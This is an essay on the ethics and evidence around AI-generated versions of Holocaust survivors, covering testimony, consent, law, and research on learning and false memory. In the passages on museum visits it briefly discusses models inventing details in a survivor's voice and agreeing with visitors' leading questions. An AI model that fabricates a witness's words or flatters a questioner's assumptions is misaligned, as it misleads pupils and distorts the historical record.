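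Some philosophers think assurance matters much less. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey imagines a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately because the school requires it. Her pupils learn from her statements because they are reliable, even though she doesn't believe them. By the same reasoning, it seems right that people could learn history from a well-tested chatbot. This reasoning helps much less with what happened on the platform. To know that a model is reliable about Rosa's private memories, someone would need a record of them, and there is none for what she left out of the interview. Neither Moran's view nor Lackey's, then, gives pupils a reason to believe invented details of a survivor's life. The two views differ over cases such as a correct fact about the labour camps delivered in Rosa's voice, where the pupil does learn something although Rosa never said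 it.

### The permissive argument

Defenders of AI-generated survivors can argue that testimony was never as pure as the strict argument suggests. The French historian Annette Wieviorka argues in *The Era of the Witness* (1998) that a testimony expresses what a society values at the time as well as what the witness lived through. She criticized Spielberg's project, whose interviews typically ended with the survivor's family joining in on camera. Interviewers, editors, translators and indexers also shape what the public hears, and clip-matching software now sets the order. On this view, a language model is one more influence, and a museum can at least label it.

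The defender can add that Rosa is dead, and that for many pupils the alternative to a generated Rosa is an hours-long tape in Polish that they will never watch. If a carefully marked reply led even some of them to the tape, a museum that refused to build the system would have protected her words from alteration, but those pupils would never have heard them.

None of this shows that every use is acceptable. Danaher and Nyholm propose a test for digital duplicates in general, the Minimally Viable Permissibility Principle, which Kozlovski and Makhortykh quote and apply to Holocaust survivors. Creating and using a duplicate is permissible if:

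- there is informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
- it has at least some minimal positive value;
- people who deal with it can tell what it is;
- its makers take appropriate steps against harms and risks;
- there is no reason to think the situation requires a person's real, authentic presence.

As Danaher and Nyholm word the principle, meeting all five conditions is enough to make a duplicate permissible, but a duplicate that fails one might still be acceptable for some other reason. Kozlovski and Makhortykh treat the conditions as requirements, which seems the safer reading when the subject is a murdered people. They conclude that a survivor's duplicate can meet the conditions on value, transparency and presence, but find the conditions on consent and harm difficult.

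The value condition is easy to meet, since Danaher and Nyholm intend it only to exclude gratuitous or negative uses. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think this may be too low a bar for survivors of genocide and would rather ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Almost any working exhibit has some value, but to show that its benefits outweigh its risks, a museum would need to know what visitors learn from it and what false beliefs they form.

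On transparency, they consider the risk of deception fairly minor, because visitors would meet the duplicate in a museum or classroom and would probably know that the survivor had died. They also want visitors to be able to tell which replies reflect the survivor's testimony and which the model made up. A sign at the door is enough to prevent the deception, but distinguishing the replies requires tracing each one to its source, and they acknowledge that current models are hard to interpret. So their conclusion that duplicates can satisfy the transparency condition holds only for systems that label each reply, not for a duplicate that only introduces itself as AI.

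They illustrate the presence condition with an advertisement that Google ran during the 2024 Olympics, in which a father asks the chatbot Gemini to help his daughter write a fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Viewers objected so strongly that Google withdrew the advertisement. A fan letter matters because a fan wrote it, and better prose from a chatbot doesn't make up for the fan's absence.

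Kozlovski and Makhortykh acknowledge the view that only someone who experienced the events can testify, and that a digital duplicate of a survivor therefore only simulates testimony. They think this view has merit but call the debate "increasingly theoretical", because once no survivors remain, people will be able to encounter them only through recordings and writings. The useful question will then be what ethical and historical standards these must meet.

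### Does "everything is mediated" answer the strict view?

This argument answers one version of the objection, that no substitute for a living survivor is acceptable. Few people hold that view, which would also rule out books and videotapes and soon leave nothing to teach from.

The reply is much weaker against the argument about assurance. A tape puts a machine between Rosa and the pupil, and a translation adds another person, but both pass on something Rosa said. The sentence about calling Emil's name passes on nothing she said. A genuine letter and a forged one may both come by post, and telling them apart matters more because the recipient can't meet the sender.

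A requirement for authenticity still applies when nobody can meet it any longer. When the last witness to a crime dies, a court works with the statements that witnesses left and accepts that some questions will stay open. It doesn't appoint someone to say what the witness would probably have added. Many survivors are also still alive, so museums can ask them what they would accept.

However, the two sides disagree less than this suggests. Kozlovski and Makhortykh concede that generative AI may call into question whether the result is still testimony. The strict argument shows only that generated answers aren't testimony, which doesn't make them unacceptable. The remaining dispute is over whether something that isn't testimony may say "I" in a survivor's voice and with her face. People recognise a witness by these signs, so a label has to counteract them throughout the conversation.

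### Why accept a novel and reject a generated image?

Novelists and film-makers have long invented words and faces for people in the Holocaust. Jana Keck, in the essays edited by Lee and colleagues, points out that if authenticity meant "only what really happened", historians would have to dismiss novels, television series, animated documentaries and comics. A synthetic image can also feel authentic because it stirs real emotion. Keck leaves the general question of authenticity open, but argues that with current tools and practices, heritage institutions should not use generative AI to imagine what nobody can see. She prefers human-made art based on testimony and research, such as Amy Kurzweil's drawings of undocumented parts of her grandfather's life.

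Part of her reason is that drawings like Kurzweil's don't look like photographs, so they create no illusion of visual accuracy. This is a good objection to photorealistic pictures, but it has little to do with AI. A model can produce something that looks like a pencil sketch, and a special-effects team can make a fake newsreel without AI. Wilkomirski's readers were deceived because he called his book a memoir. If he had published the same text as a novel, they would not have been misled.

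Her other reason, that the art should be rooted in testimony and research, does separate the artist from the image generator. Kurzweil can explain why she drew her grandfather as she did and which parts she guessed. Someone using Midjourney can explain the prompt and why they kept one picture out of four, but not why the face has that nose. In the same collection, the UCLA lab accepts that *Schindler's List* and Dimensions in Testimony also create a feeling of contact with the past, but traces that feeling to decisions people made about evidence, ethics and style. This reasoning defends careful fiction better than fiction in general, since plenty of Holocaust novels owe little to research.

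Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, who led the 2023 recommendations as Victoria Walden, questions the premise of the comparison with fiction. Her essay for Lee and colleagues follows the cultural theorist Stuart Hall in treating representation as a system through which people build shared understandings of the world. Film-makers select, construct and edit to convey something about the past, which is why scholars can write about a Polish or a Soviet cinema of the Holocaust. Midjourney, by contrast, breaks a prompt into tokens and uses probabilities to recombine visual conventions, detached from the cultures that gave them meaning.

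She calls the way these models work non-representational, but she calls their outputs "post-representational". The outputs go beyond representation but remain closely tied to it, because the training data come from particular cultures and viewers interpret the pictures with habits learned from photographs and films. She thinks institutions should use AI where probability helps, such as in sorting and analysing very large collections. She would not use it to reproduce testimony, as the Anne Frank chatbots attempt to, and she has the same doubts about the conversations in Dimensions in Testimony, even though every word in them is real.

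Richardson-Walden's account describes the model well but leaves out the people who use it. The SPD decided to have Jeanette Wolff speak and to release the result. The World Jewish Congress chose what Anne Frank would be doing in its clip. Both organizations selected and edited with a message in mind, so critics can judge their videos as they would a film. The account fits a live chatbot much better. When a pupil asks an unanticipated question, the developers have set limits on the reply, but no one has chosen it, and the museum's staff may not know what it was until they read the log.

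## Who can consent to a survivor's words being extended?

If a museum's staff don't know what an AI-generated version of a survivor will say until they read the log, the survivor can't have known when she signed her release. Most survivors signed long before anyone could have asked them about AI-generated testimony. According to the USC Shoah Foundation's *Collecting Testimonies*, the Foundation recorded most of its interviews between 1994 and 1999. An archive that wants to extend a testimony will still look first at the signed release.

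### What the releases allow

The USC Shoah Foundation's *Interviewee Release Agreement* (2012) gives the foundation the copyright in the interview. The foundation may use it edited or unedited, alone or with other material, in any medium "now known or created in the future". It may translate the interview and use the survivor's name, likeness, voice and biography in connection with these uses, anywhere and forever. It can also license the interview to others, but only for projects it believes have educational or historical value. The form does not mention synthetic voices or computer-written answers. The foundation assures survivors that they keep their life stories and that it is obtaining "only the rights to this particular videotaped interview".

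Yale's Fortunoff archive asks for similarly broad rights. Its director, Stephen Naron, shared the current form for *Those Who Speak* (2025), an essay in the Yale student magazine The New Journal. Survivors who sign it grant unrestricted rights to use their image and likeness, but they can add conditions, such as keeping the tape closed for some years. Naron said a small minority do, and that the archive keeps to their restrictions in perpetuity. The current form doesn't show what a particular survivor signed in 1985, so someone would have to check her file.

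Copyright ownership can also vary within one collection. Ringelheim, Donahue and colleagues (1998) explain in *Oral History Interview Guidelines*, written for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, that the release determines who owns the copyright. Without a signed release, the interviewer and the survivor own it jointly. By 2007 the museum had more than 100 agreements to house other people's interviews.

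Walden and Marrison report that archives tend to ask for "general copyright" consent, which legally lets them use a recording as they wish. Many still add a separate tick box for social media. An archive that asks separately about social media clips will find it hard to argue that general consent covers an AI-generated answer the survivor never gave.

Releases include phrases like "created in the future" because courts may otherwise limit an old licence to old technology. In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures* (1988), a US appeals court held that a 1969 licence to use a song in a film shown in cinemas and on television did not cover videocassettes. Such a phrase covers new ways of delivering the interview to an audience, but it doesn't help much with a generated answer, because that answer isn't in the interview.

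### One signature, seven permissions

Leon Adler, a survivor invented for this example, gave an interview in 1996 and died in 2010. Suppose he signed a form with the same wording as the 2012 one, though the foundation's real 1996 forms may have differed. His signature would have to cover several different things.

| Permission | Does the 2012 wording cover it? |
|---|---|
| Recording the interview | Yes |
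| Keeping it in an archive | Yes |
| Reusing it in films, lessons and exhibitions | Yes, edited or not |
| Letting software choose which clip to play | Probably, as a new medium for the same interview |
| Training a model on it | Unclear; the foundation owns the copyright, but the form doesn't mention training |
| Cloning his voice | Arguably for a translation, since the form covers both translation and voice |
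| Having the clone say new things | Doubtful |

For the last row, a lawyer for the foundation could argue that a generated reply combines the interview with "other materials", which the form permits. Leon's daughter could point to the sentence limiting the foundation to this particular interview. Her argument seems stronger than the lawyer's when a pupil asks about something Leon never discussed, but it is weaker when the model only shortens what he said.

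Winning the legal argument would not show that Leon had given informed consent. The Oral History Association expects interviewers to obtain a narrator's "knowing agreement" and explain the risks before the interview. In 1996 an interviewer could have warned Leon about bad editing, but not about a program that would answer strangers in his voice.

The USC Shoah Foundation is stricter with other people. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) for the online archive forbid visitors to prepare derivative works. Its *Terms of Use* for copies of interviews grant a "revocable limited license" for personal use, which recipients may share with their families. If Leon's daughter accepted those terms with her copy, she might need the foundation's permission to build a public chatbot of her father, though the foundation might not legally need her permission to build one.

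### Could a survivor agree to this at all?

A living survivor can be asked for consent, but Kozlovski and Makhortykh doubt that it would be fully informed, because many survivors are very old and may struggle to understand how AI works. This is a stronger objection to seeking consent with a long technical form than with a demonstration. Walden and Marrison describe projects that involve survivors and their families from pre-production onwards. A museum could let a survivor question her own duplicate for an afternoon and read its answers. She could then spot invented details, such as a brother she never had, without knowing what fine-tuning is.

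Kozlovski and Makhortykh also worry that survivors who badly want their stories to reach people may agree too readily. Naron said that most survivors are happy to sign without restrictions because they gave testimony so that it would be used. Wanting to be heard is a good reason to agree, but it becomes a problem if a museum implies that pupils will listen to nothing else. A fairer offer would let the survivor choose a clip-based version, a generated one, or neither. According to USC Dornsife, the makers of Dimensions in Testimony did at least ask themselves whether to go on if survivors didn't like the medium.

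The unpredictability of the answers is a harder problem. Kozlovski and Makhortykh, citing the philosophers Jurgis Karpus and Anna Strasser, question whether people can meaningfully consent to a system that may answer questions they never answered themselves. They also ask whether a digital duplicate might be, like slavery, something nobody can truly consent to.

The comparison to slavery goes too far, because a slave loses the power to refuse anything later, whereas a survivor can set limits on a duplicate and name someone to shut it down. People also agree to things they can't foresee. A patient consents to an operation without knowing which complication she will have, and a politician lets a press officer answer questions she hasn't seen. But the patient has been told roughly how often each complication occurs, and the politician can issue a correction the next day. A survivor can't correct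 a duplicate after her death, and museums don't yet have reliable error rates to give her while she is alive.

The law limits similar arrangements between people. In common-law countries a power of attorney ends when the person who gave it dies. Her executor can then pay her debts and license her memoir, but he can't give interviews as her.

A survivor can probably consent to a process, such as a model that uses only her own interviews and refuses questions about forgiveness, and to some risk of error, but she can't consent in advance to each sentence the model generates. If the model tells a boy in 2041 that she forgave the guards, she has at most accepted the risk of such a mistake.

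### Advance instructions and second thoughts

Better instructions from survivors would reduce the guesswork. Walden and Marrison's participants wondered whether archives should ask survivors about purposes instead of technologies. A question about letting strangers put a testimony in a new context would still be relevant after a question about social media had gone out of date. For generative AI, an archive could ask, "May someone else compose words and have them spoken in your voice?" If someone had asked Leon, he might have written that an archive could translate his testimony and clone his voice for the translation, but nobody could write answers for him. He could also have named his daughter to decide doubtful cases.

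A living survivor could approve a fixed set of generated replies, much as the Oral History Association's *Best Practices* (2025) recommend letting narrators approve an interview. If the system keeps generating new replies after she dies, her approval covers a shrinking share of what visitors hear.

A survivor who consents might later change her mind, or her family might want to withdraw consent on her behalf. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask who could withdraw consent after a survivor's death and how anyone would enforce the withdrawal once a digital duplicate was in use. Enforcement depends partly on the system's design. If the program looks up passages in her transcript, staff can delete the transcript and the voice file. If developers fine-tuned a model on her interviews, they generally have to discard that version and train another without them. Nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded,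 so an archive could offer a meaningful right of withdrawal only if it kept the system on its own servers.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that consent may matter less as the Holocaust recedes, since the idea of asking Julius Caesar's permission is almost comical. This is partly right, because a false Leon would most hurt the people who knew him, and one day none of them will be alive. That day is some way off, since a grandchild born in 1990 could easily live into the 2070s. But once they are gone, nobody will be able to hear a reply and object that Leon never talked like that, so some mistakes will be harder to catch.

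### Archives, families and disagreement

When a survivor has died without leaving instructions, Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that either the archive or the family could decide for her. The archive has the tape, the release form and staff who know the collection, but it may also want an attractive exhibit. Some releases bind the family regardless of who decides. Columbia University Libraries' *Sample Oral History Agreement* (2018), for example, covers the narrator's image, voice and likeness and binds heirs.

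Archives have reasons to be more careful than their forms require. Naron (2026), in *Das Fortunoff Video Archive for Holocaust Testimonies*, connects Yale's rules on ethical use with the archive's acceptance among survivors. Survivors in New Haven helped start the project and met at the home of one of them, William Rosenberg, to raise money for video equipment. They entrusted their tapes to people they knew. Walden and Marrison found that organisations usually go beyond their legal duties, and some show new products to survivors or, if the survivors have died, to their relatives.

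Some survivors told archives that they did not want their testimonies used in certain new museums because they disapproved of the museums' plans. Walden and Marrison's participants were unsure how long such a refusal should count, since a museum's ethos can change. These survivors objected to where people would hear their own words, so it would be rash to assume that they would have accepted words invented for them.

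Tali Kantor Lieber, who wrote the essay in *The New Journal*, was in a class at Yale when she first watched the testimony her great-grandparents had recorded in Queens in 1989. She trusts the archive's staff but is troubled by the thought of academics watching it. "I am not willing to share my great-grandmother," she writes. She objects to sharing the original tape, and would presumably object more to a generated version. Lieber had known her great-grandmother Hana, who cooked chicken soup and answered all her questions, whereas Amy Kurzweil never met her grandfather.

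Lieber also explains that Hana was the heroine of nearly every story she told, surviving because she was daring and quick-witted. Lieber and her mother don't believe that Hana was cleverer than the people who died. They think she told her stories this way to make sense of incomprehensible luck, but a listener couldn't learn that from the tape alone. A model trained on the tape would probably repeat the pattern in made-up stories of her cunning. Hana's family might recognise the pattern, but a pupil could conclude that people survived because they were clever.

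Even families are imperfect judges. After several viewings, Lieber could no longer tell which stories she had grown up with and which she had learned from the tape. If a duplicate told new stories about Hana for years, her relatives might start to remember those too.

Relatives may also disagree with each other. The Israeli company D-ID faced this when it animated pictures of women who had died as a result of domestic violence. Partnership on AI's *How AI video company D-ID received consent to digitally resurrect victims* describes how the team sought explicit consent from parents, siblings or children, who then helped write the scripts. If some relatives agreed and others didn't, the team left the woman out.

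That rule is simple and prevents a company from relying on the consent of whichever brother is most enthusiastic, but it becomes very restrictive in a large family. If each of a survivor's eleven children and grandchildren independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, all eleven would agree only 31% of the time. Relatives talk to each other, so this figure is only a rough illustration. Walden and Marrison's participants raised further problems. Children's wishes may not match their parents', archives often can't find the relatives, and a rule requiring family consent would favour survivors whose families are already active in Holocaust education. If the Nazis murdered a whole family, no relatives remain to give consent.

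A family's agreement also doesn't settle what a dead person may be made to say. In 2025 an Arizona court watched an AI video of Christopher Pelkey at the sentencing of the driver who had shot him dead. His sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him* (2025) quotes the victims' lawyer, who thought the video would affect everyone in the room because it was a message of forgiveness. Wales knew her brother and may well have been right about him, but forgiveness is especially hard to offer for someone else. Eva Kor forgave only in her own name, and in *The Sunflower* Simon Wiesenthal describes leaving without a word after a dying SS man asked him, as a Jew, to forgive the murder of other Jews.

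Wales later shut herself in a closet and recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing, in case her family ever needed her voice. The recording is generous, but it gives her family a way to generate new speech in her voice without any guidance on what she should be made to say.

### What the law protects

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to dead people's data, but member states may make their own rules. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death, and France lets people leave instructions for their data. The UNESCO Chair in AI and Human Rights' *Guidelines for the ethical use of digital archives of testimonies* identifies this gap as a problem for archives of mass violence. It also asks whether a witness's original consent would cover an interactive avatar trained on the archive.

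The GDPR defines consent narrowly. It must be specific, and the person can withdraw it at any time, which is awkward for an archive that intends to keep recordings permanently. According to Walden and Marrison, the British Library no longer uses the word "consent" on its forms, and the Oral History Society advises against relying on consent as the legal basis for handling interviews. An archive may still have a survivor's informed consent in the oral historian's sense while using another legal basis, such as the public interest.

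The GDPR does protect living people whom a testimony mentions. If a generated version of Leon falsely said that a neighbour had informed on his family, and she was still alive, she could invoke the regulation's requirement that personal data be accurate. Leon could not have invoked it over false output about himself, because he was dead.

German courts protect the dead more directly. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court left in place a ban on Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, whose unscrupulous hero resembled the late actor Gustaf Gründgens. The court held that the state must protect a person's dignity even after death, but that the broader right to develop one's personality ends at death. A living person can object when someone attributes to her a statement she never made, as the court explained in a 1980 case brought by the politician Erhard Eppler. Because the broader right does not survive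 her, her relatives generally have to show something more serious, such as a gross distortion of her life. If she named someone to defend her memory, that person can act instead.

German law's protection of a dead person's dignity has no fixed term and weakens as memories of the person fade. In 1989 the Federal Court of Justice applied it to forged watercolours signed with the name of the painter Emil Nolde, who had died 33 years earlier. A forged signature is fairly close to a generated testimony, since both attribute to a dead person something that person didn't make. The commercial side of the personality right lasts only ten years after death, as does the relatives' control over pictures of the dead person.

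Disparaging the memory of the dead is also a crime in Germany. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the relatives, but they can act without one against public statements if the person died as a victim of Nazi rule and the insult relates to that. This allows prosecution even when the victim's whole family was killed. However, a well-meant, sentimental answer from an AI-generated version of a victim would hardly count as disparagement.

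In the United States, protection depends on the state.

| State law | Whom it protects after death | For how long | Relevant exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, with digital replica rules since 2025 | People whose voice or likeness had commercial value at death or because of it | 70 years | Scholarship; documentary, historical or biographical portrayals, even partly fictional, unless they are meant to pass as authentic recordings and do |
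| New York, in force since 2021 and strengthened in 2025 | Performers, and people with a commercially valuable identity, who lived in the state when they died | 40 years | Works of educational, political or public interest |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 2024 | Anyone, famous or not | 10 years, longer if heirs keep using the rights commercially | Scholarship; portrayals of people as themselves, unless they are meant to pass as authentic recordings and do |

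These laws would give Leon little protection. California's covers only voices with commercial value, which his probably lacked. New York's covers only people who died after it took effect in May 2021, and Tennessee's initial ten years of protection would have run out in 2020. Even for a survivor who died last month, a release that already grants the use of her voice and likeness might count as the consent these laws require.

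The exemptions make sense because without them an heir could stop a historian from making a critical documentary. But legislators wrote these laws mainly to stop companies from profiting from a dead singer or passing off a fake as genuine. A museum that clearly labeled its digital replica of a survivor and charged nothing could invent half the answers and probably not break any of these laws.

### Witnesses to wars that are not over

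Almost everyone whom a Holocaust survivor's testimony could have endangered is now dead, but a witness from a current war may have parents or neighbours within reach of the soldiers she describes. If an AI duplicate of her adds a plausible detail, such as that a family on her street hid her for two nights, armed men could come looking for that family because of something a model made up. The UNESCO Chair's guidelines warn that misusing even a dead witness's data can endanger other people.

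She may also have to testify in court. The International Criminal Court can alter a witness's face and voice to protect her, and a clone made from an unaltered interview would undo that protection. If the clone got a date wrong, a defence lawyer might confront her with the discrepancy, and she would have to explain that a program had generated the wrong date. The UNESCO Chair in AI and Human Rights' *Principles for Ethical Use of Digital Testimonies of Victims and Witnesses* (2026), the programme of a Paris symposium, lists talks on the limits of witnesses' consent at the International Criminal Court and on digital testimony from displaced people.

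Displacement makes it harder to refuse. A refugee who depends on an aid organisation for food may not feel free to turn down its request for an interview. She may also feel safe when she signs but be in danger a year later, after the front has moved. Walden and Marrison cite the archivist Julie Botnick, who argues that archives should keep discussing consent with people and let them renegotiate it. It is too late to do this with Leon, but an archive can still telephone a living witness before each new use.

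Synthetic faces can also protect witnesses. For *Welcome to Chechnya*, a 2020 documentary about gay people fleeing persecution, David France's team digitally covered the faces of those in danger with those of volunteers. Viewers could still see the fugitives' expressions and hear what they said, and the film-makers invented no testimony.

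## What do audiences learn and believe?

*Trading faces* (Welker, France and colleagues, 2020) reports that test viewers did not find the substitute faces in *Welcome to Chechnya* eerie, so film-makers can evidently disguise witnesses this way without putting audiences off. But viewers can like someone on screen and still misunderstand what happened to her, so museums also need to know what visitors learn and believe.

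The makers of interactive testimony promise that it will teach audiences as well as move them. Bloom's *Missed Connection* quotes the Shoah Foundation, which describes its recording of Pinchas Gutter as "redefining inquiry-based education". Her own evidence is a set of vignettes about using the recording with her students. These can show how an encounter feels, but not whether students learned more than they would have from a film. The best evidence on that comes from a trial in German classrooms, though the trial involved no AI.

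### Live witnesses, videos and transcripts

*Learning Historical Thinking With Oral History Interviews* (Bertram, Wagner and Trautwein, 2017) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 35 ninth-grade classes (900 pupils) to four groups. Ten classes met a witness in person, ten worked with a video interview, ten worked with a transcript, and five had their usual history lessons on a different topic. The witnesses were four people who had opposed the East German regime and lived through its fall in 1989.

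The comparison was unusually well controlled. One visiting teacher taught all thirty classes that studied the revolution. According to the Hector Research Institute of Education Sciences and Psychology's *Empirical research on Eyewitness Interviews*, the unit took six and a half lesson periods, and its three versions differed only in whether a double period featured the witness, a video or a transcript.

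Pupils took tests before the unit, straight after it and two to three months later. Some questions covered facts about East Germany. Others tested whether pupils understood how historical knowledge works, for example that a witness speaks from one perspective and that any account of the past is a reconstruction. Pupils also rated their own interest and progress.

The University of Tübingen's *Oral history in history lessons* (2017) found that classes that studied the revolution outscored control classes on four of five achievement tests, but the control classes had been studying something else. The comparison between classes that met a witness in person and those that used video or text is more informative. Pupils who met a witness were more convinced that they had made progress, both right after the unit and months later. Yet right after the unit, they scored lower than the video and text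 classes on two achievement measures and higher on one. According to the paper, they were less clear about the need to treat a witness's account critically.

The trial supports the conclusion that pupils' sense of how much they had learned was a poor guide to their scores. This is a problem for museums, which often judge an exhibit by asking visitors what they thought of it. The university's broader claim in its press release heading, "more fun, less learned", is too strong, because two scores were lower but one was higher.

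Bertram attributes the result to an "aura of authenticity", the historian Martin Sabrow's phrase. On this account, people who were there are so credible that pupils who meet them struggle to keep a critical distance. This is plausible, but unlike the other classes, the live classes both had a person in the room and could ask that person their own questions. Recorded interactive testimony lets pupils ask questions without the person being there, so none of the four groups matches it. Pupils may also find it easier to challenge a former dissident than a survivor of Auschwitz.

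The same researchers then tried to make the aura less overwhelming. In a second trial, fifty teachers taught their own classes, a total of 1,301 pupils, about the years after German reunification. Classes in two of the groups heard from two witnesses of the same generation, one from the East and one from the West, either in person or on video. The witnesses talked about everyday life, and the researchers hoped that hearing two perspectives would remind pupils that each was partial. Totter's *Effects of Working With Eyewitnesses* (2026), a dissertation on the trial, refers to "remaining differential effects" between the live and video versions, so the new design does not seem to have eliminated the difference. A museum could still borrow the idea by letting visitors ask the same question of two recorded survivors who remember things differently.

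Critical understanding is also hard to measure. For *Standardized assessment of historical thinking competencies in an intervention study*, Totter, Wagner and Bertram (2024) wrote 58 questions, tried them on 354 pupils and used 38 in the second trial. The questions about working with historical accounts were reliable enough, but those about the nature of historical knowledge had weaknesses in both reliability and validity. Researchers distinguish pupils who treat history as a copy of the past, those who treat it as mere opinion, and those who test accounts against evidence. A study of whether a generated survivor makes pupils more credulous would need a good test of these differences.

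### Interactive testimony in Munich and elsewhere

The Munich project LediZ (short for the German for "learning with digital testimonies") has recorded interactive interviews with the survivors Abba Naor and Eva Umlauf. It set out to bring this kind of interview into German schools (Kolb, *Evaluation of the Interaction with a Digital 3D Testimony*). *Effects of Visual Modality on Conversations with Interactive Digital Testimonies* (Kolb, Maiolo and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with these recordings and reviews the few earlier evaluations.

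| Evaluation | People | Comparison | What the researchers looked at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in Testimony, Pinchas Gutter | 25 and 28 | Recording against a live survivor | Length of engagement, connection with the story |
| LediZ, Abba Naor, first study | 46 | None | Ease of use, emotion, quality of the conversation |
| LediZ, Abba Naor, second study | 74 | None | Emotional connection, immersion |
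| Kolb and colleagues, first experiment | 82 | Sound only against video, in a room or online | Experience, sense of presence, emotion |
| Kolb and colleagues, second experiment | 51 | Flat video against 3D | The same, plus physical discomfort |

In the Dimensions in Testimony study, a larger share of people could connect with Gutter's recorded story than with the live survivor's. But Kolb and colleagues point out that the study included no test of statistical significance and left out many details of its method. With groups of 25 and 28 people, chance could easily produce a gap of twenty percentage points.

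In Kolb and colleagues' first experiment, adults with an average age of 34 listened to a survivor's story for twelve minutes and then asked questions for up to half an hour. Those who could see the survivor found the experience more exciting, at 4.6 on a five-point scale against 3.7 for sound alone, but overall ratings for presence and emotion hardly differed. The setting had a clearer effect on distress, which averaged 3.3 among people in a room with other visitors and 2.6 among people at home.

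In the second experiment, 3D strained people's eyes, and participants preferred it by 51% to 49%. The paper also reports that 3D increased attention and awe, but it prints identical averages and test results for both, so one set may be a copying mistake. One participant expected to remember much more after seeing a survivor in 3D. Nobody tested this, and Bertram's pupils are a good reason not to accept such predictions without evidence.

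The interviews afterwards were in some ways more useful than the ratings. One participant didn't mind a mismatched reply but wanted to know what question the survivor had originally been asked. Museums could easily display the original question, which would restore some of the context that Papier says editors remove. Another participant, who had only heard the survivor, said that without video someone could claim the words were fake or did not come from a real witness. This participant treated a face as proof, as most people reasonably did until recently, but AI can also generate a survivor's face.

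About half the participants across the two experiments were university students, and only 4% said they never came across the Holocaust in daily life, so they are a poor guide to how a bored fifteen-year-old would react. In *Design Choices for Interactive Digital Testimonies to Preserve Conversations with Contemporary Witnesses*, Kolb (2025) leaves it to future research to compare learning from these recordings with learning from a living witness. Neither these evaluations nor Gamber's close observations in Los Angeles compare an interactive recording with an ordinary film of the same survivor. The evidence therefore supports the claim that many people find interactive testimony moving and absorbing, but not yet the claim that it teaches better than film.

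### Trust across four generations

Trust in AI-generated content may also differ between generations. *Can AI make Hitler cry?* (Rosenthal, 2025) compared how four generations of Holocaust families see such content about the Holocaust. The first two generations, usually defined as survivors and their children, cared most about emotional authenticity and were sceptical of AI. The third and fourth trusted digital platforms and AI tools more, and the fourth also encountered the Holocaust through short videos on TikTok and Instagram.

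Rosenthal calls this a "Generational Trust Gap" and argues that the youngest have found a new way of engaging, but also warns of gamification and trivialised trauma. Age could explain much of the gap, since a survivor's great-grandchildren are also young and grew up with smartphones. A researcher would have to ask people of the same ages whose families had no connection with the Holocaust to separate the effect of age from that of family generation.

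Measuring attitudes doesn't show whether anyone learned anything, or whose trust was better placed. A survivor's daughter can compare a generated version of her mother with the woman she grew up with, but a great-grandson who never met the survivor may trust it more simply because he can't hear what is wrong. Researchers would learn more by playing all four generations a mixture of genuine and invented statements and counting how often each group can tell them apart.

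### False memories and false beliefs

In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 people a set of photographs. After an unrelated task, participants saw either the same photographs or versions that AI had altered or animated. Those who saw animated versions of altered photographs later reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and they were more confident in those false memories.

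People can form false memories without seeing a fake video. For *Face/Off* (2023), Murphy, Ching and colleagues told 436 people about film remakes that don't exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith. On average, 49% of participants falsely remembered a given remake, but deepfake clips were no more likely to produce false memories than short written descriptions. A museum that worries only about generated faces may therefore overlook the risk that written text will also mislead visitors.

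Talking with a chatbot can also give people false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery. Some of them then answered questions that assumed things that had not happened. People questioned by a language model that reinforced their answers formed over three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a written survey. The false memories were still there a week later.

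These experiments resemble a museum visit less than their titles suggest, because their participants had first seen the real photograph or the real robbery, and later material distorted what they remembered. A pupil has no memory of Auschwitz to distort, so if a generated Rosa Lindner says that she kept her brother's cap for as long as she could, he acquires a false belief about Rosa, much as he might from a bad textbook. False memory becomes a risk if his class watched her 1996 tape the week before, because he may later be sure that he heard her say it on the tape. Relatives and living survivors are the most at risk of false memories, since they have real memories of the people and places.

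In a museum, the visitor asks the questions and the program answers, so the danger is a leading question from the visitor. A pupil who asks "How long did you keep the cap?" has assumed that Rosa kept it, and a model that tends to agree with people will supply a length of time.

In an older experiment, *Changing history*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed 299 people pictures of two famous protests. Some saw a picture of a peaceful 2003 demonstration in Rome that had been doctored to include aggressive demonstrators. They remembered the event as more violent than people who saw the original did, and they were less inclined to join a protest. This experiment is probably a better guide to museum visitors than the robbery experiment, because most visitors also know the past only through pictures and other people's accounts.

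Conversation with a model can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. But the model argued from evidence as a chatbot and did not claim to have witnessed the events, so the result supports using AI as a separate narrator more than using it to generate a survivor.

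### What a label does

A label can change how people respond emotionally to the same video. In *Really? It depends!*, Zachrich, Wagner and colleagues (2024) told some viewers that the person in a video was describing her own experiences, others that she was acting, and others that the account was a reconstruction. The Hector Research Institute of Education Sciences and Psychology reports that this description alone affected how emotionally involved people became. A museum that labels a generated survivor as AI-generated therefore gives visitors a different experience than it would without the label, and can't assume that results from unlabelled tests still apply.

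It is less certain that a label stops people from believing what they see. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who had read a warning and accepted that the video was fake. If this carries over to testimony, pupils could know that a model wrote Rosa's reply and still picture her holding on to the cap.

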